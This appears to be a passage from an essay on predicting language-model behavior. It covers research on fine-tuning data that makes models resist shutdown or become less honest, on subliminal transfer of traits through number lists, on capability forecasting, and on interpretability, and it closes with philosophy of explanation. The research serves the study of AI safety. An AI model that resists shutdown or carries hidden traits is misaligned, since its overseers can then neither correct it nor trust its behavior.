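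OpenAI had already published its work on persona features when the paper on bird names appeared at the end of 2025. The result would have been easier to predict by then, since old names readily suggest an author from an earlier time. But Marks and colleagues present it as a surprising result that their theory explains, not as one that anyone used the theory to predict.

Ye and colleagues gave machine-learning researchers examples from 64 of their datasets and asked them to predict which of the eight behaviors each dataset would cause. After excluding four participants who missed a deliberately obvious case, they had 168 predictions from 21 people. Many datasets caused several behaviors, and a prediction counted as correct if it named any of them, so random guesses would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86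 percent of the time.

Both scores seem less impressive because 67 percent of these datasets made the model more likely to resist being shut down. Someone who always gave that answer without reading the data would have done slightly better than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave it when it missed the behavior the dataset was built to cause. If we count only that behavior, the researchers were right 21 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing.

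The test was also meant to be hard. The search had favored datasets whose effects other language models couldn't guess, so people might do much better on ordinary training data. But the problem also occurs outside artificial datasets. Ye and colleagues cite a set of business-skills examples that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out to make the model less honest after release.

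Internal measurements may be better predictors. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

### Numbers from a model that liked owls

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls and fine-tuned a second model, the "student", on the rest. The student then also preferred owls, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

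Asking who would write such data does not help explain its effect, because lists like "412, 533, 654" aren't associated with owl lovers or any other kind of person. Some other numbers do have such associations. In a follow-up to the experiment on insecure code, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on numbers such as 666 and 1488, and these also caused misalignment. People associate 666 with the devil and 1488 with neo-Nazis, so a reader can guess what sort of person would choose them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the owl numbers destroyed their effect, although the data still contained the same numbers.

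The teacher and the student mostly have to start from the same weights. This is the most telling evidence against the numbers carrying a hint about owls that a model could use through its world knowledge, because a different model should be able to use such a hint too. Evans compares the owl numbers to a fingerprint that only a model of the same origin can use. By contrast, 72 percent of the datasets made by Ye and colleagues worked in all five other models.

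### A step in the teacher's direction

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose that teacher and student both start with the weights $\theta_0$, and that training the teacher to like owls moves its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. This also slightly changes its outputs on other subjects, including numbers. To a good approximation they change by $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each weight at $\theta_0$. The student now takes one step of gradient descent to make its own number outputs more like the teacher's. For a squared error and a step size $\eta$, that step is

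$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher's training changed the number outputs at all, the student moves partly in the same direction, which is the one that made the teacher's answers favor owls. This holds even if the data never mentions owls.

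A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Let $a$ control the model's preference for owls, and let its score for writing the number 7 be $2a + b$. Both weights start at zero. Training raises the teacher's $a$ to 0.1, so its score for 7 rises to 0.2. The student is trained only to match that score. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises its $b$ by 0.02 and its $a$ by 0.04, which gives it a slight preference for owls. In a student with a different origin, the score for 7 might be $-2a + b$. Matching the teacher would then lower $a$ by 0.04 and reduce this student's preference for owls.

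The theorem guarantees less than the experiment found. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the student's first step, close to the shared starting point, whereas real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence that the agreement can last longer, but this evidence comes from small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The theorem also assumes that training has changed the teacher's weights, but in the main experiment the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its system prompt.

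### A prompt that acts like a vector

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to close that gap. The researchers recorded the teacher's residual stream with a prompt such as "You love cats" and with a neutral prompt, and averaged the difference. Adding this vector to the model's activity had much the same effect as the prompt. The student's activity shifted in a similar direction during fine-tuning, and undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the new preference. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student gained almost no preference for cats. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 30 students trained on numbers moved an average of 26 percent of the way along their teacher's direction.

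This account also explains why the preference doesn't pass between different models. The vector for cats affects a model's choice of numbers in ways that are unrelated to the meaning of "cat" and differ from model to model. When Blank and colleagues added the open model OLMo's own vectors to it, OLMo became worse at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote under the corresponding prompts.

Blank and colleagues could use the vectors to predict which preferences a student would pick up. For 16 animals, they measured how often adding the vector made the original model name the animal as its favorite, and then trained a student for each. The two results correlated at about 0.75 in Qwen. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect, and none of those students learned the preference. Peacocks were an exception. The vector worked well, but the student learned the preference only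 after ten passes through the data instead of two. Knowledge of animals, or of what people write about them, would not have produced these predictions.

### An effect that depends on the settings

Subliminal learning is much less robust than emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B only for a few animals. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced much of the variation to the method of fine-tuning. LoRA, a popular and cheap method, leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns a correction to it:

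$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated it can be. Qwen named the wolf as its favorite animal in 8.9 percent of answers before training. After training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate was 1 percent at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues got the same result in three models. OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method, so nobody outside the company can check whether the original results depend on LoRA too.

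The system prompt mattered just as much. The table shows results at rank 8, which Cloud and colleagues used for Qwen, as the percentage of answers that named the wolf. The first two prompts identified the model as Qwen or ChatGPT.

| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8 | 18.8 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.9 | 97.9 | 13.0 |
| None | 1.6 | 18.0 | 19.9 |

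A student trained as ChatGPT named the wolf almost every time when tested as ChatGPT and almost never when tested as Qwen. For students trained as Qwen, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt.

These results fit poorly with the theorem, which concerns ordinary gradient descent and doesn't cover LoRA. When Blank and colleagues trained language models, the preference didn't transfer with ordinary gradient descent, but it did with Adam, a common variant that scales the step for each weight separately. They found that the training signal had a small, steady component in the teacher's direction, as the theorem would suggest, but that a few weights with very large gradients overwhelmed it unless Adam scaled them down. Another group has reported transfer with ordinary gradient descent after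 adjusting the settings, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce it. The two teams also disagree about Llama 3.1, where Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning and Nief and colleagues didn't.

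## How well people and internal measurements predict a model's answers

Machine-learning researchers did only slightly better than chance when Ye and colleagues asked them to predict the effects of fine-tuning data. It should be easier to predict whether a chatbot will get an ordinary question right. Several studies have tested how well people can do this, and how much it helps to have a record of the model's past answers or access to its internal activity.

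### A forecasting game

Carlini's *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023) is a web game with 28 questions. The first is "What is the capital of France?", shown with the correct answer, "Paris". The player enters the probability that the launch version of GPT-4 answers correctly.

The game scores players by log loss, the same measure that developers use in pretraining. If a player enters the probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$ when GPT-4 is right and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is wrong. Entering 90 percent gives a loss of 0.11 if GPT-4 is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Entering 50 percent gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ either way, so a player whose average loss is higher would have done better by entering 50 percent for every question.

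Players easily predicted the answer about France, with an average loss of 0.118, the same as if they had all entered 89 percent. Their average loss was also below 0.69 on a question about integration by parts, but above that on the other 26 questions. Over the whole game it was 1.40.

A player can have a high average loss without usually guessing wrong, because log loss heavily penalizes overconfidence. Carlini's results page lists one player's losses next to the averages. This player made three near-certain predictions that were wrong. Each had a loss of 6.9, and together they made up 60 percent of the player's total loss. Carlini also chose questions that would surprise people, and asks readers to send in more that "reveal surprising capabilities or weaknesses". Players would probably have done much better on a random sample of what people ask chatbots.

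Still, the game shows that knowing the correct answer can be of little help to a forecaster. A player who can already see "Paris" on the screen needs to know which questions GPT-4 tends to get wrong, rather than any geography. Those may not be the questions that people find hard. Players lost more on a question about the best move in tic-tac-toe (2.22) than on one about the best move in chess (1.39), although tic-tac-toe is a much simpler game.

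### Judging a model like a person

We expect a student who solves a hard physics problem to manage elementary arithmetic too. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people apply this reasoning to language models. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks.

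Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that seemed likely to do so. People's revisions were often reasonable for a human student but wrong for a model. When Llama 2 70B worked out a quantity in economics correctly, participants became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong. In another pair, it correctly tracked soccer players as they swapped positions, then failed on a problem with almost the same wording.

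A stronger model can therefore give its user more wrong answers than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user gives the first model only arithmetic problems and gets no wrong answers. Because the second model does so well on hard problems, the user gives it problems from all three subjects. If the subjects come up equally often, a third of its answers are wrong.

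To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored people's estimates with

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, $b$ is the person's estimate that it will be right, and $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. This weighting suits a user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50 percent for $\alpha = 1$ and 99 percent for $\alpha = 99$. They averaged the score over pairs of questions and divided by the highest score possible for that model. At the 50 percent threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. At the 99 percent threshold, it had the worst, 0.379, and the small model Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

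When $\alpha$ is 99, right answers hardly count, and the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. On those questions, people gave GPT-4 about a 62 percent chance of success and Alpaca about 61 percent. This small difference is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on beliefs that a language model estimated from the survey. The score also doesn't reflect that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes. The more convincing result is that, for all eight models, people had high trust in the model on the questions it got wrong.

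### Rating what a question demands

A forecaster can predict more accurately with a more detailed description of each question and a record of how the model did on similar ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. Most concern a type of reasoning or knowledge. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Other rubrics cover how much work the question involves and how unusual it is, since a model may have memorized common questions.

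A language model scored 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the rubrics and rated how hard each answer was to guess. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict success from these 19 scores. They compared it with a version of Llama that they had fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text, and with a classifier that used only an average of the question's word vectors.

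They measured the predictions by AUROC, also written AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a random question the model got right above a random one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. These are the averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

| Questions | Rated demands | Fine-tuned Llama | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
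| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings lost less of their predictive value on new material than the other methods did. The classifier took four seconds to train on an ordinary processor. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*.

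The method did worse on models trained to reason. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that the test contained too few very hard questions. Today's models are much stronger than o1, which dates from 2024, so the ratings would need to extend well beyond the levels in this study.

These predictions need thousands of the model's earlier results, but not its weights or the correct answers to the new questions. They explain a wrong answer by saying that the question demands more of some ability than the model has. This is more informative than an average score, but it largely restates how the model did on other questions with similar demands. It doesn't explain why the model lacks the ability or show what it will write instead of the correct answer.

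Language models can also learn from another model's record. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet on whether other models would answer correctly. They were very good at predicting models that got nearly everything right, but this was easy because they could simply bet on success. On hard questions, they were mediocre at predicting the stronger models but soon noticed that weaker ones, such as Gemma 2B, tended to fail on tasks like large primes. There were few hard questions, so this result is tentative.

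Stronger models may be easier to predict in another respect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's "beliefs" from some of its outputs and uses them to predict others. For example, if a model's answers imply that it considers a statement 80 percent likely, we would expect it to accept a bet worth taking whenever the statement is more than 60 percent likely. The study tested such predictions on subjects and types of instruction not used to infer the beliefs. More capable models were more consistent across these settings, so predicting their answers required less information about each setting. We can make such predictions without knowing whether the statement is true or where in the network the belief might be.

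### Tracing a correct answer back to its cause

Even a detailed rating may not show that a small change in wording will cause a mistake. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model's internal activity could predict such mistakes. In one of the paper's five tasks, Llama 3 8B had to say whether an item's price was between two limits. It was right 96 percent of the time when the prices were in dollars, but 91 percent when the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, even though this didn't change the arithmetic.

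The correct method has two comparisons, one with the lower limit and one with the upper. The researchers first find the activity that represents each comparison when the model answers correctly. They then use a procedure they call *counterfactual simulation* to check whether the model still makes these comparisons on a new prompt.

Suppose the new prompt asks whether an item that costs 7 lira is between 5 and 10, and the model says yes. The researchers copy the activity for the comparison with the upper limit into a run on an older prompt, where an item costs 12 dollars and the limits are again 5 and 10. The model would normally answer no to the older prompt, because 12 is above the upper limit. If the copied activity really means "below the upper limit", the answer should change to yes. They repeat this with many older prompts and average the results:

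$$P(y \mid v) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_{V \leftarrow v}(y \mid x_i).$$

Here $v$ is the copied activity, $V$ is the part of the network it replaces, $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the older prompts, and $y$ is the answer the method predicts for each of these prompts after the swap. A high average suggests the model reached its new answer in the usual way, which the researchers take as a sign that the answer is correct. A low average suggests something else in the prompt produced the answer.

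Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with two simpler methods, the model's confidence (the probability it gives its own answer) and a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They tested all three on ten altered versions of the five tasks, with changes such as typing errors, another language or a distracting passage. Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods. With the lira sign it scored 0.86, while confidence and the probe both scored 0.63.

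The procedure had no such advantage on the unaltered questions of MMLU, the multiple-choice test, where it scored 0.79 and the model's confidence scored 0.81. Huang and colleagues note that the test ranges from international law to abstract algebra, so its questions have little in common except their format. The procedure works best when researchers already know what steps a correct solution needs, which they learn from understanding the task. It also requires a run on the new prompt, so, like first-token entropy, it mainly helps us decide whether to trust an answer we already have.

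### Predicting answers the model hasn't given

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, set a harder test as a contest. Competitors receive an olympiad mathematics problem and a model that has solved it, and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions of the problem. In a geometry problem, for instance, the organizers can change the lengths of a triangle's sides and calculate the new answer with a short program. A model that solved the original may still fail the altered versions, because it may have relied on a shortcut.

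Before the contest opened, the organizers tried two methods on a small DeepSeek model. A probe of the model's activity at the end of the problem was right 58 percent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty during its written reasoning was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These figures are uncertain by about 8 and 10 percentage points, respectively, so the probe may have been hardly better than guessing. Neither method involved working out how the model had solved the problem, which the contest is meant to encourage.

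One run can also help predict future runs. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a separate predictor to estimate how consistently a reasoning model would behave if run again, and how much its behavior would change if the input changed. Measuring these directly takes dozens to hundreds of new runs for each input. The study needs those runs only to produce training examples, and the trained predictor then needs just one run per input. Most earlier work with probes predicted something about the run in progress, such as whether the model was about to refuse a request.

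The clearest case of using a mechanism to predict a commercial model's output is still the prediction that "@@" would disrupt Claude's line breaks. But that test used an input designed to cause a particular mistake, and forecasters usually can't choose the inputs.

### Attention that predicts a rule and works against it

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made predictions from internal activity on familiar inputs alone. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two different rules. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule accepts a string if

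$$o(n) = c(n).$$

The nesting rule also requires that a parenthesis never closes before it has opened:

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". The counting rule also accepts "())(" because it has two parentheses of each kind, but the other rule rejects it because the third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened. The researchers left strings like this out of training, so a model could get every training example right with either rule. They used 1,000 such strings to find out which rule each model had learned.

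Most models consistently followed one of the two rules. A small group used a simpler method and judged the new strings by their first symbol, although these models had scored at least 99 percent on familiar strings. Someone who knew only the training data and the scores could not have told the three groups apart.

The attention patterns were more informative. Before a model accepts or rejects a string, it gathers information at the end of the string. In some models, an attention head there distinguished positions where too many parentheses had closed from other positions. Models with at least one such head on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. This makes sense, because checking the nesting rule requires finding out whether too many parentheses have closed at any position.

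Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads helped. They forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols, which removed the pattern but left the rest of the network unchanged. Some heads had always given most attention to the violations of the nesting rule. Models with these heads followed the rule less well after the change, as expected. Other heads attended to the violations only if the whole string had too many closing parentheses, and otherwise attended to the remaining positions. Models whose heads did this on the unfamiliar strings followed the nesting rule *better* after the change, so these heads had been making the models follow the rule less well, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it.

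A fever similarly helps a doctor predict that a patient has an infection, although the fever is part of the body's defense against it. Prediction requires only that two things reliably occur together. A causal explanation must also be right about what would happen if we removed one of them, and "this model follows the nesting rule because this head looks for violations" is wrong about that for these heads.

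In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained 79 models to turn English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model has to move the main verb's "does" to the front. Models with an attention head that attended to this word were more likely to apply the correct grammatical rule to new sentence types. Disabling the head barely changed which rule they applied.

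Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues predicted different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features gave the most reliable predictions. Huang and colleagues predicted which prompts one model would get wrong, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models had learned. Li and colleagues could see the association between a head and a rule because they compared hundreds of models trained on the same task, which a company with only one large model can't do.

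The parentheses experiment also shows that causal tests can miss what attention heads do if they use only familiar inputs. Disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but it had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs and fail on others.

### Doubts about features

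Predictions based on a mechanism can be only as reliable as the description of that mechanism. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should meet three standards. A test should be able to prove the claim wrong, other researchers should get the same result when they repeat the work, and the claim should predict behavior that nobody has observed yet. They rated four types of method, and none met all three standards. Probes came closest, since they met the standard of repeatability and might meet the other two.

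Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding features, failed the second standard. The features they find depend on the text they were trained on. For example, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but it didn't transfer to ordinary web text. Strengthening a feature to change a model's behavior also works well on some inputs but fails on similar-looking ones.

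Lee and colleagues use a translation example to show why this matters for prediction. Spanish requires a gender for "the doctor", so a model translating from English has to choose one. Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron active for "doctor" could then represent the profession or the gender, and no training example could distinguish them. The two interpretations lead to different predictions about a woman who is a doctor, but we would have to test the model on such a case to find out which is right.

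They rated attention patterns worst, as failing all three standards. The failing grade on prediction seems too harsh given the experiments with parentheses, although those used tiny models with a known set of possible rules. In a large model, nobody can list in advance all the rules it might have learned.

### Are single neurons easier to read?

Researchers began searching for features because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

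In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and attributes much of the apparent mixing in the image model to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job if we count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as inneratom-ai (2026) reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions of a computation in terms of neurons can be as simple as descriptions in terms of features.

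*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, supports part of this. It examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active in two questions on unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely. In about 1 percent or less of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

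If these findings hold up, they should make results easier to reproduce. Teams that study the same model's neurons are studying the same objects, whereas two autoencoders trained on the same model can produce different features.

It is less clear that neurons will make a model's outputs easier to predict. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, calls neurons predictable in the sense that a written description lets us predict when a neuron will be active. But the model's answer depends on many neurons together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved generally represent related concepts.

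The number of neurons to read also grows with the size of the model. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one Qwen model, and its loss rose by 2.9 percent. When inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in 23 open models, the share of neurons that a Gemma 3 model needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest version to 21.5 percent in the largest. The largest version still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token because it is so much bigger. As with pretraining loss, a small average rise can occur alongside large failures on rare inputs.

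testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related point by comparing the new results with an original aim of the field, which was to anticipate problems that users hadn't yet discovered. A description that fits a neuron on the text researchers have examined may not fit it on text they haven't.

For some practical tasks, training on examples still works better than reading neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), researchers chose neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labeled examples.

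Internal measurements matter more when a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, because an observer then has less evidence. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. His team at Anthropic used to focus on fully understanding a network's mechanisms, but now prioritizes nearer-term safety work, such as detecting misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words. The team also studies models at several levels of abstraction.

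### Comparisons nobody has made

None of these studies directly tests Nardo's claim that learning about the world helps more than learning about transformers. A direct test would ask subject experts, whom Nardo recommends consulting, and people who know the mechanism to predict the same model's answers to the same new questions before anyone runs the model. Carlini's players and the participants in the survey by Vafa and colleagues received no information about how the model worked, so we don't know whether a lesson on tokenizers or a list of active features would have improved their predictions.

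We can't compare the published scores directly. Counterfactual simulation reached 0.86 on prices in lira and rated demands reached 0.81 on new tasks, but the scores come from different models and different questions. Counterfactual simulation also uses a run on the new prompt, while rated demands use only the question. Applying both methods to the same questions could show how much the internal measurement adds to a good description of the task, and whether it is worth the many extra runs.

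In nearly all the tests, forecasters also predict only whether an answer will be right, not which wrong answer the model will give. Knowledge of the mechanism or of the training data might be most useful for predicting specific wrong answers. For example, GPT-J's method of addition makes some wrong sums more likely than others. Nobody has tested whether interpretability researchers could predict wrong answers across many subjects, or whether they would do better than someone who had read a few hundred of the model's earlier mistakes.

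## What makes one level of explanation the right one

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued for decades about how to choose between explanations of the same event, and many of their arguments apply to language models. Nobody has yet run a contest to see whether subject experts or people who understand a model's mechanism are better at forecasting its output.

### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), David Marr proposed that we can understand an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution is. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the problem and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers which physical parts carry out those steps. In one of Marr's examples, a cash register gives the same total whatever order the cashier enters the items in. This follows from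 the rules of arithmetic, whether the machine contains cogs or chips.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts at the computational level with the training objective, because people chose it and therefore understand it. For the algorithmic level, it borrows methods from psychologists, who infer how people think from their errors and their judgments of similarity. The implementation level covers the neurons, circuits and features that interpretability researchers study.

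The training objective can lead to surprisingly specific predictions. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time if it was 29. The cause is frequency in text, as it was for GPT-4's errors on ciphers, and the number 30 is more common than 29.

Ku and colleagues also compare models with ideal solutions. The probabilities of an event $A$ and its opposite should add up to one, so that

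$$P(A) + P(\neg A) - 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities GPT-4 gave for related events systematically broke rules of probability theory, as people's do. The theory can't explain why a system violates it, so researchers have to look for the cause at another level.

Marr's scheme has no separate level for world-level explanations. When a model completes "36 + 59 =", we could describe its problem as addition, which puts facts about numbers at the computational level, or as predicting web text, which puts facts about what people write there. We would expect 95 under either description. But the two descriptions lead to different expectations when the model has to count a list of 29 letters, and Marr's scheme doesn't determine which problem the model is solving.

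In one sense, we already know all three levels, because developers choose the objective, write the program that multiplies the matrices, and run it on chips that engineers understand well. Yet *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that researchers fail to predict many of a model's abilities from its objective, data and architecture. They know the program that trains and runs the network, but nobody wrote the algorithm that the trained weights carry out.

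### A square peg and a round hole

In a 1975 essay, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a board with two holes, one round and an inch across, the other square and an inch high. A square peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, fits through the square hole but not the round one. The reason is geometrical. The peg's diagonal is

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\sqrt{2} \approx 1.33 \text{ inches},$$

which is more than an inch, and both the peg and the board are rigid.

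A physicist could in principle reach the same result by calculating the path of every particle in the peg. Putnam thought this calculation would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it hides the two facts that matter, shape and rigidity, among countless facts that don't. It would also apply only to this peg, while the geometric explanation applies equally to wooden and steel pegs.

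"Paris is the capital of France" has the same advantage over a list of one model's activations, because it covers every model that has learned the fact. But the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1999 that whether we should prefer broad explanations depends on what we want from them. The particle calculation covers fewer pegs but gives more detail about this one, which some people need.

The geometric explanation also fails if the peg isn't rigid. A peg made of warm wax might squeeze through the round hole, and to find out when wax becomes too soft, we have to study wax. The world-knowledge explanation of "Paris" has similar unstated conditions. For example, the model must have stored the fact and be able to retrieve it when the question is worded this way. We could learn when these conditions fail by studying the mechanism, or by asking the model many questions and checking its answers.

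### Treating a model as if it had beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as having beliefs and goals, and expect it to do what would achieve the goals if the beliefs were true. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recount his example of a chess program. It is usually more practical to suppose the program "wants" to protect its queen than to work out its next move from the code. They stress that we can do this without believing the program wants anything.

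The intentional stance helps explain why Cleo Nardo's advice to study the world works as often as it does. If a system is well informed and aims to answer correctly, the easiest way to find out what it "believes" is to look up the facts. Dennett also recognized that the stance fails when a system malfunctions, and that we then have to consider its design. When chatbots counted two r's in "strawberry", for example, people had to consider the tokenizer to explain the error.

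Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare the "strawberry" mistake to a limit of perception, because the model never receives the separate letters. They draw on the distinction in linguistics between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion). The comparison is reasonable because we know about the tokenizer independently of the mistake. But if we could attribute any wrong answer to performance, no answer would count against the claim that the model knows something, and the claim would be useless for prediction.

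### How specific the cause should be

Stephen Yablo offered a test in 1992 that helps choose between descriptions of a cause. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet triangle. The right explanation is that the triangle was red. It would be misleading to say she pecked because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at a crimson one too. Saying she pecked because it was colored is no better, since she would have ignored a blue one.

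Yablo called such a cause proportional to its effect. It has to meet two conditions:

- It is *enough*, meaning that the effect would still have happened if the cause had taken a different specific form, such as crimson instead of scarlet.
- It is *required*, meaning that the effect would not have happened if only some broader description had been true, such as "colored" without "red".

The most specific explanation of why a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France would list the exact value of every number in the network during the run. That is too specific, because developers often round a model's weights to save memory, and the rounded model will normally still answer "Paris". "The model predicts the next token" is too broad, because it would be true of any answer. A better explanation is that the model represents France and a request for its capital, and has stored Paris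 as the capital. In the Dallas experiment, Claude answered "Sacramento" when researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, which suggests that explanations at about this level of detail can work.

The right level of explanation also depends on what we want to explain. Suppose that "Paris" and "Lyon" are the only possible next words and that the logit of "Paris" is higher by 6, which gives it a probability of 99.75 percent. Suppose also that rounding the weights reduces the difference to 5.9 and the probability to 99.73 percent. We then need the exact weights to explain why the probability was 99.75 percent, but not to explain why the output was "Paris".

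However, we can't use Yablo's test to choose between the world and the mechanism, because it only helps us decide how specifically to describe a given cause. "Scarlet" and "red" describe the same triangle, one more specifically than the other, but the location of the French government and the activity in a network are different links in the chain of causes behind the answer. Still, the best description of the mechanism contains the words "France" and "capital", so a researcher couldn't have arrived at it without knowing something about the world.

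### Paris rather than what?

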